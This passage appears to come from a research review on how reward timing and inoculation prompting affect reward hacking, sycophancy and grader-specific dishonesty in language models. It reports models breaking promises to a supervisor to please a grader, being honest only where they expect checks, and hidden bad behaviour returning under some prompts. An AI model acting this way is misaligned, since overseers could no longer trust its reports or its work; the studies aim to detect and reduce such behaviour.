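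They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
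| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On average across 14 tests, the later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against leadership and no grader was involved. The shift was therefore specific to the grader, not a general tendency to act on whatever the documents contained.

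Training that rewarded cheating on programming tests had a similar effect. On one style choice, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points in the model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The evidence for a trend over training comes from a single run and mostly short programming tasks. The researchers also did not compare rewards given before and after the consequences, so the results cannot show that the reward's timing caused the shift. The late version broke few promises when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, but this honesty disappeared when the documents described a different grader. So even a model trained with accurate hindsight ratings might be honest only where it expects someone to check.

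### What the model can change

Liang et al. and Farquhar et al. both try to stop a model from influencing its own score, but they disagree about the timing of feedback because they study different kinds of influence.

| Source of the reward | What a model could change to raise it |
|---|---|
| A customer's rating before delivery | The customer's expectations |
| A customer's rating after delivery | What the customer buys, but not what the product can do |
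| The result of an event that is already over | Nothing |
| Tests that the model wrote | The tests |
| An overseer's approval of a plan | The overseer's opinion of the plan |

In the shopping experiments, the screen's resolution was fixed before the conversation began. A lie could change the purchase but not the screen, so waiting for the outcome exposed the lie. Forecasting events that are already over is safer still, because nothing the model writes can affect them. In the programming and camera experiments, the model's earlier actions determined what the later measurement would show, so waiting for the outcome made the measurement less trustworthy.

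MONA's approval is a foresight value because it depends on what an overseer expects after reading the model's proposal. A model could therefore influence it through the kind of persuasion that Liang and colleagues found in immediate ratings. RLHS does not protect against a model that can affect the later rating in other ways, such as by steering customers toward products whose faults appear only after they have given their rating.

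The choice should therefore depend on the task. Feedback given in hindsight suits a single piece of advice about facts the model cannot alter, while approval in advance suits a long task in which the model could alter the tests, the records or the people who will judge it. Farquhar and colleagues rank simulated outcomes between the two for safety. A model trained on simulated outcomes at least has no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks.

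### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Developers often have to train on data that already contains cheating or flattery, but they can limit the harm by changing the request instead of the feedback. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed this idea at the same time, and both called it inoculation prompting, in papers titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

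In the numbers example, suppose the only test checks that n = 5 gives 1, 2, 3, 4, and the training data contains a function that returns those four numbers whatever n is. The function passes the test but is useless, and fine-tuning on it would teach the model to cheat this way. Inoculation prompting keeps the function but adds an instruction to the request, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case." The function now fulfils the request. When the model is later used without the instruction, it is less likely to cheat.

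Inoculation resembles hindsight relabelling, especially Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, which paired wrong answers with an instruction to give a wrong answer. But relabelling uses failed attempts to teach the model something the developer wants it to learn, while inoculation ties unwanted behaviour to a request that the developer hopes nobody will make. Relabelling also requires someone to examine each attempt, whereas inoculation can put the same sentence before every example. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they added such sentences to clean data.

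The researchers tested inoculation by fine-tuning on four kinds of flawed data: code written to pass one test, restaurant reviews with a misleading pattern, mathematics conversations that taught the model to agree with users, and abusive replies from Reddit. Inoculation reduced the bad behaviour in all four, with little loss of the skills they wanted to teach. With two of the four prompts for the coding task, the model wrote more correct solutions than before training, even though every training example contained a cheating solution.

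The prompts that worked best were usually those that produced the most bad behaviour before training. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the model had not learned to follow instructions and ignored them all.

Small changes in wording could have large effects. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy far more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Developers also need to know in advance which behaviour to describe.

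Tan and colleagues showed how selective the method can be. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish," the model later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals.

They also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, misbehaves in unrelated conversations. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, though the model still learned to write insecure code.

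Their explanation is that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. Fine-tuning on a token pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If an instruction to cheat raises p from 0.01 to 0.9, then 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.1. To test this, they first taught a model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. Afterwards, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. A similar test with a character who wrote in capitals worked less well.

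### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

Both 2025 papers tested only fine-tuning, where the bad answers are already in the training data. In reinforcement learning, an instruction to misbehave can produce more misbehaviour to learn from. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that models given inoculation prompts began exploring risky advice earlier in training.

Prompts that present cheating as acceptable can still limit wider misalignment in models that learn to cheat. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to cheat under such prompts had wider misalignment scores very close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Using invented documents to teach a model that cheating is acceptable did not protect it, although the model expressed this belief when questioned.

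Kohonen argues on the forum LessWrong that developers should not use inoculation to prevent reward hacking itself, because inoculation mainly prevents bad behaviour from spreading to other situations.

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* proposes avoiding the problem by changing the prompt between generation and training. The model writes its attempts under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then is trained on them as if they answered a prompt that permits it. Any remaining cheating is therefore paired in training with a prompt that allowed it. The method reduced sycophancy and several kinds of cheating on code.

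### Hidden behaviour that returns

Inoculation often leaves the bad behaviour in the model, and certain prompts can bring it back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated versions of GPT-4.1 that had looked safe on standard tests misbehaved under some harmless instructions. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the behaviour returns most strongly under prompts whose internal activity in the model resembles that of the inoculation prompt. Developers could use this similarity to look for dangerous prompts before releasing a model.

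One remedy, from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), is to mix in clean examples without the inoculation prompt. This narrows the range of prompts that bring the behaviour back and helps the model keep the traits the developer wants. Unlike the original method, however, it requires answers known to be clean.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replace the English instruction with a new token that users cannot type. They first train the token to stand for the bad behaviour, with the rest of the model frozen. They then use it as the inoculation prompt and remove it before release. In a test on reckless advice about extreme sports, one Qwen model inoculated with an English prompt and clean examples gave misaligned answers 32 per cent of the time when a user typed that prompt. With the new token, the figure was 0.1 per cent.

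The new token hides the behaviour without deleting it. In two of the three models tested, attackers with the model's parameters could find strings that restored part of it. This matters in practice because, as Africa and Holmes report, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in high-risk parts of training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

The new token also did little to reduce sycophancy, the fault closest to the dishonesty that Liang and colleagues set out to prevent. Without inoculation, the Qwen model confirmed users' wrong answers 29.8 per cent of the time. An English inoculation prompt with clean examples reduced this to 17.7 per cent, but the new token reduced it only to 27.4 per cent.
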